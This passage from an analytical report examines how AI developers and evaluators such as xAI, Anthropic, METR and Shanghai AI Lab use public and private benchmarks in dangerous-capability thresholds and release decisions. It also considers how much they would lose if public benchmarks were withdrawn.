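In a version dated 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) still named the Virology Capabilities Test, WMDP, BioLP-Bench and Cybench as tests it used. But none of them had a release limit. The two numerical limits were on other tests:

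- Grok had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in a private set on biology and chemistry, which xAI developed with SecureBio.
- Grok had to be dishonest less than half the time on the public MASK test.

The first limit concerns Grok's willingness to help, not its ability. That result is vulnerable to gaps in the private questions but not in WMDP. A model with extensive dangerous knowledge could also pass by refusing to share it.

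To test cyber capabilities, xAI relied on outside assessors, who gave its models realistic tasks that required finding several flaws and exploiting them in sequence. The assessors found the models less capable than a human professional. xAI then decided that training and instructing Grok to refuse criminal requests was enough for the time being. Cybench was also on its list of tests, but xAI's policy bases this decision on the outside assessments.

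xAI continued to test for dangerous capabilities in 2026, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers weapons, cyber and harmful manipulation. But the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 no longer names benchmarks or gives numerical thresholds. In it, xAI (2026) says it may use public and internal benchmarks and also considers evidence such as attempts by human experts to draw out harmful behaviour. The final decision is an "overall judgment" that takes account of how reliable the tests were.

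This change makes a mechanical mistake less likely, because a high or low score on one benchmark no longer determines the decision. It also makes the decision harder to check. Anyone can recalculate how far o4-mini is from Shanghai AI Lab's line, but outsiders can't tell how much weight xAI gave to WMDP or Cybench, or whether it still uses them.

### Thresholds described in words

Most Western companies describe the capability that would worry them but don't specify how to measure it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares policies from twelve developers, including South Korea's Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. In December 2025, METR found that nine of the twelve policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It singled out xAI and Magic, a company that develops coding models, for relying heavily on numerical benchmarks.

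In the version METR reviewed, Anthropic's threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training create or obtain and deploy weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI had a similar threshold for helping novices create known biological or chemical threats. No multiple-choice score can show directly whether a model has reached either threshold, so each company has to combine several kinds of evidence and make a judgement.

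Public benchmarks can still be part of that evidence. When Anthropic assessed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it ran trials with novices, tested whether the model could automate work on acquiring a pathogen, and measured its accuracy on LAB-Bench. A blind spot in LAB-Bench would have weakened this assessment, but the trials could still have revealed the danger.

METR found seven policies with commitments to draw out a model's full abilities. The policies of xAI and Magic, the two companies that relied most on benchmarks, contained no such commitment. Failing to draw out those abilities would do the most harm at companies like these, because they would have less other evidence to correct a low score. Magic did promise to develop more detailed tests with experts before releasing its most advanced coding models.

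Google DeepMind combines early-warning tests with a broader assessment of each risk (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026, it added a lower tier of capability levels in some areas to identify less extreme risks sooner. The lower tier gives the company more chances to act before a model becomes very dangerous, but only if its tests detect the capability.

Legal requirements may lead companies to rely on numbers again. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by METR, requires companies that sign it to define measurable levels of risk. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The passages METR quotes from the two documents don't require a public benchmark, and a company could meet a requirement for measurement with a private test or a trial with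 people. But public benchmarks are cheaper and ready to use, so smaller companies may well choose them.

### Public tests as a first screen

Under METR's template, a company first runs inexpensive tests, including the public benchmarks ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench, and carries out a fuller evaluation if a model reaches any of the thresholds. The template leaves the threshold values blank, but companies are to set them well below expert performance. o4-mini's BioLP-Bench score would therefore be enough to trigger the fuller evaluation, whatever its score on ProtocolQA.

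In the second stage, people without specialist training might attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model. Testers also have to try as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as an attacker with full access to the model would, which may include training the model further. A false alarm in the first stage therefore leads to more testing rather than a ban.

Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because the better tests then never take place. Suppose, for illustration, that a public test misses 20% of dangerous models, a private test misses 5%, and their errors are independent.

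| How a developer uses the tests | Dangerous models that pass |
|---|---|
| Public test only | 20% |
| Private test only for models that the public test flags | 24% |
| Private test only, on every model | 5% |
| Both tests on every model, acting on either warning | 1% |

The second arrangement lets through the 20% of dangerous models that the public test misses, plus 5% of the remaining 80%, for a total of 24%. It misses more than the public test alone because the private test can clear models that the public test flagged but can't catch those it missed. It does correct false alarms and save money. A developer with an excellent private test could therefore still depend heavily on a public one.

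METR's template reduces this problem by including general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. A model that did poorly on the biology tests would still go on to the second stage if it did well on the general ones or had special training on biological or chemical data. These checks should catch many capable models that the biology tests miss, but not a generally weak model with one unusual, dangerous skill, unless its training data pointed to that skill.

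The Frontier Model Forum recommends comparing a new model with earlier ones, but this comparison can have the same weakness. If a developer concludes from LAB-Bench and WMDP that a new model is no more capable than an old one, it may decide that further tests are unnecessary. That safety decision would be based on public scores, even if the company's policy contained no numerical threshold.

### Private tests and restricted releases

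Western evaluators can check many public results against private tests. AISI keeps its high-risk tasks secret. CAISI has a partly private version of CVE-Bench, its own set of sensitive biology questions, and PortBench. These tests would remain useful even if developers trained their models on every public benchmark.

But a private test isn't necessarily a good measure of danger. CAISI's biology questions and xAI's private set both test whether a model will answer, not whether its answers are correct. Neither can replace a test of whether a model could help someone complete the work.

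The published Chinese evidence depends much more on open material. Shanghai AI Lab took all its biology and chemistry tests from published benchmarks and has publicly described its own PACEBench.

But the lab doesn't depend on public question sets for every kind of risk. To study persuasion, it recruited 8,913 people, each of whom discussed three topics with AI models that tried to change their opinions. It then placed most of the models in the yellow zone for persuasion. A similar trial in biology would be slower and more expensive, and would need a laboratory and harmless substitutes for dangerous materials.

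It is unclear how many private tests other Chinese organisations have. CAICT, the government research institute, has its own safety benchmark, but it is also unclear how much of it is secret and whether its results affect releases. Companies may run tests without publishing them. The Chinese system as a whole could therefore depend less on public benchmarks than the lab's report suggests.

Developers have restricted models because of biological risk. The lab says that OpenAI classified ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, and that Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. It attributes Anthropic's decision to the model's improved biological capabilities and to precaution, but doesn't link either company's decision to a particular score. It is unclear whether a public score has ever been the deciding reason for delaying or restricting a release,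 in China or the West.

### If every public benchmark were withdrawn

Without public benchmarks, Shanghai AI Lab would lose the basis for four of its five yellow lines in cyber, biology and chemistry, and would have to build or obtain replacement tests. The fifth is based on PACEBench, which the lab built and could keep for its own use. The lab's persuasion findings would be unaffected because they come from its own experiments. Concordia AI's monitoring platform would lose most of its evidence on dangerous capabilities in the same three fields.

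The effect on Chinese releases might be much smaller. Neither organisation can block a model, and there is little public evidence that developers follow their ratings. The loss would matter more if Chinese companies or regulators adopted the lab's lines as formal requirements, because a gap in BioLP-Bench or Cybench could then directly allow the release of a dangerous model.

Large Western developers would probably lose less without the public scores. Under its December 2025 policy, xAI would have kept its private limit for biology and chemistry and its outside cyber assessments, but lost its limit on dishonesty. Anthropic's assessment of Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have lost LAB-Bench but kept the trials with novices. AISI and CAISI would still have their private tests, though CAISI would lose an easy way to check developers' claims.

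Smaller Western companies could be in much the same position as the Chinese evaluators. A company that followed METR's template would lose its inexpensive first screen. It would then have to pay for a fuller evaluation of every model or release some models with less evidence. Access to private tests and money for human trials may therefore predict how much an organisation depends on public scores better than its nationality does.
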